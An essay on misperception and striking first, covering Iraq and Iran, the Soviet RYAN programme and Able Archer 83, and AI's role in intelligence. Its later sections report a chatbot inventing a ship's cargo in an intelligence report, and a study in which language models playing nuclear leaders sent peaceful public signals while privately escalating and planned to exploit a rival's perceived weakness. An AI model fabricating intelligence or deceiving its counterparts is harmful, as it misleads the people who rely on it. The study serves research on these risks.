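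Israel attacked on 13 June. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could produce one within a year, or even a few months. Israel called the attack preemptive, but by Netanyahu's timetable it was preventive, like Israel's earlier raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria. President Donald Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony and said Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said Iran could produce one within weeks or months if it decided to. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant buried under a mountain at Fordow.

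Some of this disagreement arose because people were estimating the time to different milestones. Iran needed perhaps weeks to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, longer to build a crude device, and, according to American officials quoted in the press, up to three years to make a weapon it could deliver. None of these estimates shows whether Iran had decided to start building a weapon. Israel said it had intelligence of weapons work. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

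### The war of 2026

Trump said the June strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of its most highly enriched uranium, which they estimated at 440.9 kg when Israel attacked.

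On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Khamenei. Trump said he was removing imminent threats. He accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme and of developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. On 2 March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a different reason: Washington had known that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by striking American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce its losses. Rubio's argument was preemptive, but the Iranian attack he described would have been a reaction to an Israeli one. On 3 March Trump said he thought Iran had been about to attack first.

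Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate on 18 March contradicted the nuclear part of Trump's case. She wrote that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it since. The same month, Grossi said the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, though he was seriously concerned about the uranium and the lack of access.

It is well established that Iran had the material for several weapons and that American intelligence did not believe it had decided to build them. It is still disputed whether Israel's evidence of weapons work was sound and how long the bombing delayed Iran's programme. American leaders were wrong about whether Iraq had weapons, but Israeli leaders could be wrong about Iran's plans and still be right that it could build a bomb at short notice. For some of them, that ability was reason enough to attack.

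### The burden of proof

The American government held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. This diplomatic position had a basis in UN resolutions, but the WMD Commission found that intelligence analysts had applied the same burden of proof when they judged evidence. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

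The better a government thinks a rival is at hiding a weapons programme, the less it will be reassured by inspections that find nothing. Suppose it puts the chance of a secret programme at 70% and believes that each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding the programme if it exists. Three rounds that find nothing should lower its estimate to 23%. If it thinks each round has only a 10% chance because the rival is so good at concealment, the same three rounds should lower the estimate only to 63%. Iraq's past deceptions justified some of this scepticism, but they did not justify treating a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. If finding a weapon would make a programme more likely, finding nothing must make it at least slightly less likely.

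Iran's president complained of the same problem in 2005, when he asked, "How can you prove that you are not a bad person?" But Iran could have done much more to answer the IAEA's questions, and no civilian power station needed uranium enriched to 60%, so it was reasonable to demand an explanation. The attacks that began in June 2025 then made any explanation harder to check, because inspectors could no longer weigh the uranium and governments had to guess where it was.

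Proving that it has no weapons programme also helps a suspected state only if the proof makes it safer. Jervis noted that further inspections could never have shown conclusively that Iraq had disarmed, and that the United States and Britain made no attempt to assure Saddam that he would survive if he gave up his weapons. Iran was negotiating with the United States before both attacks. Israel struck in June 2025, two days before the next scheduled round of talks, and the bombing in February 2026 began two days after the American and Iranian governments met in Geneva.

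## The Soviet watch for a surprise nuclear attack, 1981–1984

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union searched for signs of an American nuclear attack that the United States was not planning. The search was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB and its military counterpart, the GRU, ran it with help from allied intelligence services in Eastern Europe. The danger was a preemptive attack, whereas the wars against Iraq and Iran were mostly preventive. Soviet military writers held that whichever side launched its nuclear weapons first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in Soviet exercises the army usually struck just before NATO could.

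Historians disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to striking first. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) used East European archives to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect one in November 1983, the supposed moment of greatest danger, and never considered a preemptive strike.

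### Why Soviet leaders were worried

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made it the KGB's highest priority to warn of such an attack. His generation remembered Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Andropov led the country from November 1982 until he died in February 1984.

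Soviet nuclear forces really were vulnerable. The Soviet Union kept no bombers ready for immediate take-off and usually had only 15–18% of its missile submarines at sea. American simulations cited by the advisory board suggested that after a surprise attack it could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives.

Late in 1983, NATO was due to begin deploying a new American missile, the Pershing II, in West Germany. Soviet planners calculated that it would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. They believed its range was 2,500 km, but it was actually 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. The planners were right that Soviet forces were exposed, but they overestimated this missile and the chance that the United States would attack.

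### What officers had to report

In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in London and other NATO capitals what to look for. Some of the signs were military, such as troop movements and extra maintenance of nuclear missiles. Others were guesses about how officials behave before a war. Officers were to look for unusually full government car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners, and several former presidents arriving in Washington. They also watched for blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, museums moving their collections to safety, and the movement of gold, jewellery and paintings.

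Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The KGB and its allies settled on a final list of 292 signs only in 1986. If each sign had a 1% chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any fortnight, about three would appear every fortnight on average. As with the false alarms in a warning system, a report of one sign would be weak evidence that an attack was coming.

Many officers did not believe an attack was coming. According to the board, none of the political officers in the London station who worked mainly on RYAN thought the threat was immediate, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow demanded and rewarded such reports. When the station passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London chief had a newspaper story about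 a cruise missile exercise sent as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

These reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source, so readers there could not tell that some came from the British press. The reports seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared, and it asked for more. Moscow had ordered stations to report every two weeks even if they found nothing, but London often failed to send these reports, so Moscow was more likely to hear about a possible warning sign, such as a blood drive, than about two weeks in which nothing happened.

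### The computer model

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to the board, the model began operating in 1979 and used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic data points, chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

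The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and military chiefs would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. A partly censored passage mentions a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the deletions make it unclear whose claim this was. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

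KGB analysts had assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they read a low score as a sign of danger. If the Soviet economy fell further behind, the score would fall and the danger would appear to rise, even if American leaders had become more peaceful. A low score therefore could not show that the United States intended to attack, and treating it as evidence of American hostility was circular, because the analysts had started from that assumption.

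The weights mattered too. Suppose a much simpler model gives the Soviet Union 80 for its armed forces and 20 for its economy. If the two count equally, the overall score is 50, safely above the critical level. If the economy counts for three-quarters, the score is 35 and the country appears to be in grave danger, though neither score contains any information about American plans.

The board suspected that such a model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, pointed out in 1985 that American computers often mistook flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and said the Soviet government should distrust its own systems just as much.

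Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that October that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been producing monthly reports for years. The KGB may have already been running a model of the balance of power while it was still designing a system to process warning signs. Either way, the score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain what Soviet leaders did in November 1983.

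### The airliner and the false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people that had strayed into prohibited airspace. Later that month Kryuchkov told the head of the East German security service that Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was a spy plane. Reagan's government condemned the attack, and Soviet officials reportedly decided that Washington had engineered the incident to make sure NATO would accept the new missiles. Andropov wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

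On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The system was about a year old and could give at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged at once that the alarm was false. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, published in The Conversation, says that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. But according to Miles, the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted Petrov's conclusion, which means that he did report the alarm.

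Miles takes the General Staff's response as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack, because commanders who feared one would have challenged Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. That is reasonable, but they may also have accepted his judgment because they distrusted the new satellite system. The incident also does not show what they would have done if Petrov had told them the alarm was real.

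### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO ended a series of large exercises with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 scenario, which Miles also describes in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), began with proxy wars in the Middle East and led to a Soviet invasion of West Germany on 4 November. In the scenario, NATO then used nuclear weapons against Eastern Europe, first in limited strikes and later in an all-out attack. Staff acted out the nuclear part from 7 to 11 November.

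Some features of the exercise were new that year. NATO tested a different procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, and the scenario moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert. The board heard that some American aircraft practised taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the wider series of exercises included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, a letter published by Unredacted (2017), objects that writers often confuse the earlier field exercises with Able Archer itself, and that several of the supposedly provocative events have no firm dates.

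American officials had tried to make the exercise look harmless. According to Miles, the National Security Council told several senior figures to stay out of it, and Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff took no part.

The board described the Soviet bloc's response as unparalleled in scale. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From 4 to 10 November they stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces were on 30-minute readiness around the clock. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. On 8 or 9 November the KGB asked its West European stations to report on the alert status of American bases.

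The Soviet Union did not carry out the kind of general mobilisation that Western analysts expected to see before a war. The board thought the mixed response might mean that Soviet leaders were unsure what NATO was doing. They may have wanted to be able to retaliate without alarming NATO, since visible preparations could provoke the attack they feared.

### What Western intelligence understood

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, recommended that American forces not raise their alert when he learned that Soviet air units had raised theirs. The board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him about the Soviet fear of a surprise attack. At first, analysts did not find the lack of Soviet flights unusual because it coincided with a Soviet public holiday. They learned the full extent of the alert only two weeks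 after the exercise.

In his *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) described the exercise itself as relatively benign, but asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun preparing their own forces (quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group, in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*, 2021). The Soviet Union might have taken those preparations as confirmation that an attack was coming. The CIA's later reply, *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, called the Soviet alert "abnormally high" and the episode worrisome.

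In March 1984, British officials warned Washington that the Soviet fear might be real. Some Americans suspected the British of using the issue to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. That May, American intelligence agencies stated with confidence that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. They thought Moscow was exaggerating the danger to turn Western opinion against the missiles, and they repeated this judgment in August.

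This reading was plausible, since Soviet propaganda did have that aim. But some of the Soviet preparations were expensive. In June, William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum that listed factories switching from tractors to tanks, extended military service, and soldiers no longer helping with the harvest. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters had little reason to take these steps. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, still found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. Acheson had reasoned similarly about China in 1950.

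The board thought the agencies should have considered the consequences of being wrong as well as the likelihood of each explanation. Treating Soviet fear as real when it was only propaganda would probably not have increased the risk of war. But if the agencies dismissed a fear that was real, the United States might have kept holding exercises that could provoke an attack. Even analysts who thought propaganda was the more likely explanation therefore had reason to recommend caution.

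### Whether the danger was real

The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but admitted it could not tell how worried they were. It had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. Much of its evidence about Soviet thinking came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for the British and defected in 1985. Miles objects that most later accounts of a near-war also go back to Gordievsky. The urgent telegram he remembered from November 1983 has not turned up in any archive, and he had no access to the General Staff's plans.

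The East European documents that Miles found show much less alarm. An East German military report, written before the exercise, described the scenario accurately and explained that its escalation to nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general later said his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

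The Politburo's behaviour is also evidence against a crisis. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the Politburo never discussed the exercise. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. A preemptive strike required the Politburo's involvement, so it is very unlikely that Soviet leaders were close to ordering one.

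The evidence for an unusual military alert is independent of Gordievsky. The National Security Archive reports that American signals intelligence showed a Soviet air army making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles regards the Soviet measures as a normal response to a large NATO exercise. He says the alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's scenario turned to nuclear war, and that it would have been strange for a frightened government to relax then. The board thought the alert lasted until about 11 November, when the exercise finished. If the board's date is right, Miles's argument from timing fails.

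Former Soviet officials are not always reliable witnesses either. In 1991 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, deputy chief of the General Staff during the exercise, dismissed Gordievsky's account and said that "war was not considered imminent". But the board cites a 1984 report in which he called war imminent and compared the situation to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. He may have been exaggerating for effect in 1984, or playing down his fears in 1991.

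There is better evidence for a general Soviet fear of attack than for a crisis over one exercise. The KGB's orders to look for signs of attack were secret, and by 1985 American analysts doubted that Moscow had meant them to leak, so the orders were probably not propaganda. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study which found that American analysts had understated Soviet fears of a first strike. But Soviet leaders could fear that the United States might one day attack without believing an attack was imminent. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB, Andropov told the head of East German security that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to get their way without fighting.

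Some of the most useful evidence is still secret. Researchers have never had general access to the KGB's archives, and censors removed most of the signals intelligence from the board's report before its release in 2015. By then, Britain had released only the first page of its own study of the episode. Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official whom Miles cites, says a British report takes a calmer view than the American one. In 2024 an American appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's original memorandum. The State Department then removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its published history, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. The Archive has posted copies of those pages.

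### Reagan's view of Soviet fear

A week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack. He wanted a small group of experts to help him open channels to Moscow without being "soft on them". In his memoirs, he recalled that he began to realise in the autumn of 1983 that many Soviet officials thought the Americans might strike first.

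Able Archer probably did not prompt the diary entry. American intelligence did not yet know the full extent of the Soviet alert, and none of the president's daily intelligence briefings mentioned it then. McFarlane did not remember hearing about the exercise. Reagan had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn, including a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

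Reagan remained unsure how much of the Soviet fear was genuine. Jones and colleagues recount that he later asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether it was all propaganda. When he read Casey's list of Soviet preparations in June 1984, he called the events "really scary". He had already tried to reach Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, through a personal emissary, but the Kremlin would not deal with the emissary.

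## AI as a tool for reading a rival: a false report, force tracking and simulated crises

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme in its cargo. The mistake came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people who knew about the episode. The chatbot's mistake led the military to put aircraft in the air, whereas the KGB's computer model of the 1980s gave Soviet leaders a score to read.

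### The Chinese ship

The report came from an analyst in a US special operations command. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying the nuclear parts. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

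The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the underlying intelligence and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation before anyone acted at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

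Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, but a CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credits officials who looked into the analyst's report. If CNN is right, neither the report's author nor anyone else who handled it caught the mistake until the last check before the boarding.

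CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

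Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate. In a letter described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they argued that no intelligence report should go out with AI-generated errors, least of all one that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed country. The senators relied on press reports, so their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account of the incident.

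### Whether it almost started a war

All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already flying. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Feng's article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times attributes both phrases to CNN's "sources", as if more than one had said them.

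The Maritime Executive thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. For a war to follow, however, China would have had to respond with force and the United States would have had to fight back. Two similar American mistakes in the 1990s infuriated China but did not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people.

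These precedents are only partly reassuring, because China's navy is much stronger than it was in the 1990s and in 2026 American forces were already fighting a war nearby. Still, CNN's reporting supports the claim that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship by mistake, which is narrower than the claim in the headlines.

The purpose of the boarding was closer to prevention than preemption, since nobody suggested that the ship was about to attack, and it would not have been a first strike in the usual sense. The error resembles the CIA's mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which also concerned what a piece of equipment was for. The CIA's belief persisted through months of argument between agencies in 2002, but in 2026 commanders began to act on a similar belief, produced by one analyst using a chatbot, before anyone had seriously challenged it.

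### How a chatbot's error becomes an official report

A chatbot can describe an invented cargo as fluently as a real one. People who are unsure of their facts often write hesitantly, which a careful reader may notice, but a chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones. In the ship case, the second use of AI gave the claim the layout and tone that commanders associated with checked intelligence.

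The layout also hid where the claim came from. Commanders who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo could have asked what evidence it had used. The KGB's London station had caused a similar problem when it sent stories from British newspapers to Moscow without naming the source. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, but that does little good if a report's readers cannot tell that AI helped to write it.

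Even people who know they are using a machine may check it too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for other evidence or giving due weight to evidence that contradicts it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The crew had very little time to decide, and delay could have been fatal if the computer had been right.

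Because of automation bias, a more accurate tool can let more mistakes through. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports with a chatbot that gets 100 of them wrong. They know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 90% of the errors, which leaves 10. A better chatbot gets only 20 wrong, but the analysts have come to trust it and catch only 30% of its errors. That leaves 14, when checking as carefully as before would have left 2. If the better chatbot also lets them write three times as many reports, 42 false ones get through.

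Time pressure makes checking harder. Shen Yi, a specialist in internet governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the speed AI offers armies becomes dangerous when they put it ahead of verification. In the ship case there was time to check, because a boarding takes a while to organise and a cargo ship moves slowly. Soviet leaders who believed that a Pershing II missile could reach Moscow in eight minutes would not have had that time.

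Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional remedy of checking information against several sources. This works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 5% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, and that a report of such parts is four times as likely if the ship is carrying them as if it isn't. One report should raise the estimate to 17%, and three independent reports should raise it to 77%. If all three reports repeat the same answer from a chatbot, the estimate should stay at 17%.

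Chatbots make this kind of false confirmation easy. They can reword a claim each time they repeat it, and two analysts who ask the same model the same question may get the same wrong answer and mistake this for independent agreement. American analysts made this mistake without AI when they treated Curveball's story about biological weapons as support for their belief in chemical ones. Public knowledge of the ship incident has the same weakness, because the reports in newspapers and on websites in several countries all go back to CNN and its four sources.

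### The American military's rush to use AI

The American military was adopting AI quickly when the incident happened. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, released a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force and give leading models to all three million of its civilian and military staff. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on CNN, reported that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Officials defended the speed by arguing that the United States must not fall behind in case it had to fight China. Fear of China's future strength therefore encouraged the military to adopt tools that could give it a false picture of China's current actions.

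CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before the one involving the ship, according to The Maritime Executive, and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. The senators' letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data for a strike in Minab, Iran. The Decoder reported that the American military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one of them as a school.

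These targeting errors came from out-of-date information, whereas the chatbot invented the ship's cargo. A more capable model might invent less, but it would still be wrong about a building whose use had changed unless somebody updated the data. The bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, long before chatbots existed, also involved out-of-date records.

Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who led some of the Pentagon's early AI projects, blamed people. According to The Decoder, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of specialists makes AI more attractive to the military but also leaves fewer people who can recognise a bad target.

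### What AI could do better

People also misread rivals without AI, sometimes even when a computer has given them the correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. An automatic warning that the crew's reports contradicted the ship's data might have prevented the shooting.

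Software could have helped correct several of the earlier errors in judging rivals. A program that recorded how often satellites photographed each Iraqi ammunition depot could have warned analysts in 2002 that they were seeing more activity partly because they had more pictures. A system that had counted blood drives and full car parks for years would have shown the KGB that most of them had nothing to do with preparations for war.

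AI could also check the work of analysts, including analysts who use AI. Officials found the mistake about the ship by comparing the report with the intelligence behind it. Software could make the same comparison for every report and flag any claim that the sources do not support. The software would need to be different enough from the tool that wrote the report, because two systems with the same weaknesses might make the same mistake. The Maritime Executive noted that newer models are less likely to make things up, though they can still be wrong.

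Researchers cannot easily measure whether AI judges a rival's intentions better than people do. They can score forecasts of elections or prices because the outcomes soon become known. But governments may never learn whether a rival was about to attack, particularly if they attacked first, and wars between major powers are too rare to provide many tests. A government could therefore have little reason to trust a model's judgment in a nuclear crisis, even if the model forecasts everyday events very well. Researchers can more easily test whether AI can find ships, aircraft and missile launchers, because people can check whether they are where the AI located them.

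### Chinese companies that track American forces

In 2026 private companies in China used AI to follow American forces around Iran. One of them, MizarVision, wrote on its website that before the war it had "quickly identified the locations of weapons and equipment" in the Middle East. It also said it had exposed the refuelling patterns of American aircraft carrier groups. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company also claimed that it had tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and that it could follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia in real time.

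These companies can work largely from information that anyone can buy or collect. Commercial satellites photograph bases and ports, and many aircraft and ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. AI makes it practical to search this material continually and to combine, for example, a photograph of a tanker aircraft with the signals it sends in flight. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the companies published troop and equipment movements on social media and used them commercially. According to the same entry, the United States asked for the distribution of satellite images to stop.

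MizarVision's claims are hard to check, and the company has a commercial interest in making them. It does not disclose its data sources or list its clients, and it did not respond to requests for comment. Its claim about Venezuela is weak evidence that it can anticipate attacks, because forces may build up for exercises or to put pressure on a government as well as for an operation. To judge that ability, a client would need to know how many of the build-ups the company tracked were not followed by an attack. American concern about the images is better evidence that the tracking was useful, though officials might have worried about them regardless of what the company's AI could do with them.

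Individuals and small groups can now attempt similar work. Schuler reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, stopped a user with links to Iran who had used Claude to build a system for tracking US naval forces from public information. The user collected ship and aircraft identifiers, details of American military personnel, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also asked Claude to look for weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems. Research into those weaknesses would help little in judging American intentions, but it could help someone attack the ships.

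### Why better tracking can calm or frighten

A government that can see its rival's forces clearly has less reason to assume the worst, but the same information can help it plan an attack. The satellites that ended fears of a missile gap in 1961 also made Carl Kaysen's first-strike plan look more practical. AI could have both effects by tracking many more targets, including mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding.

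*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that Chinese military researchers feared American AI could help the United States locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. The studies are evidence of concern among specialists, but they do not establish what American AI can do or whether China's leaders share the fear.

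In the game described earlier, protecting a state's forces raised its threshold for striking first from a 1/3 to a 2/3 chance of attack. A rival that tracks the state's missiles can undo this by making them easier to destroy. The state will also use the lower threshold if it wrongly thinks its rival can find its missiles, because its belief about the tracking matters more than the truth.

A state's own tracking of a rival's forces affects its estimate of the danger. Suppose a rival is about to attack in 15% of crises, and a state without tracking cannot tell which ones. AI tracking sorts the crises into two groups. In four out of five, it shows few preparations, and the chance of attack is 5%. In the rest, it shows many, and the chance is 55%.

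| Threshold for striking first | Strikes without tracking | Strikes with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | In every crisis | In one crisis in five |
| 1/3 | Never | In one crisis in five |
| 2/3 | Never | Never |

Tracking prevents most attacks by a very frightened state, one that strikes if it puts the chance of a rival attack above a threshold of 10%. Without tracking, this state strikes in every crisis, and 85% of its strikes are mistaken, hitting a rival that was not about to attack. A state whose missiles are safe has a threshold of 2/3 and never strikes, with or without tracking. But if both sides acquire tracking together, that state sees its rival better while its own missiles become exposed, so its threshold falls to 1/3. It then strikes in one crisis in five, and 45% of those strikes are mistaken.

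Tracking is therefore safest when it reveals what a rival is preparing but not how to disarm it. Photographs of troops gathering at a border do this better than the exact position of a mobile missile launcher. Governments cannot easily get one kind of tracking without the other, because satellites and software that find tanks can also help find launchers. A state that feels exposed can move its launchers more often, build decoys or put more missiles on submarines. These steps make its forces safer, but a rival may mistake some of them for preparations to attack.

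### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments could also use AI to simulate how a rival will behave. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne loosely based the two countries on the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

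The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the other side would strike first. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's intentions, then predicted the rival's next move and gave a confidence level for that prediction. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to act on its prediction without seeing the other's move.

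Payne also built accidents into the games by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended, while its rival saw just the action. Governments face the same basic difficulty in real crises, because they can see what a rival does but have to infer why.

This design makes misperception easier to study than it is in history. Payne could compare each prediction with the rival's actual move and each public signal with the accompanying action, whereas historians still argue about what Russia intended in 1914. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled peace while preparing to escalate. One wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Another considered whether a rival's inconsistent signals indicated deception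 or poor impulse control, and recommended assuming deception. Jervis found that human leaders also tend to see a plan where there may be only confusion.

In these games, an opponent's past behaviour could be a very poor guide to how it would act under a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. The deadline worked much as 1917 did for German leaders, because waiting meant accepting a worse position.

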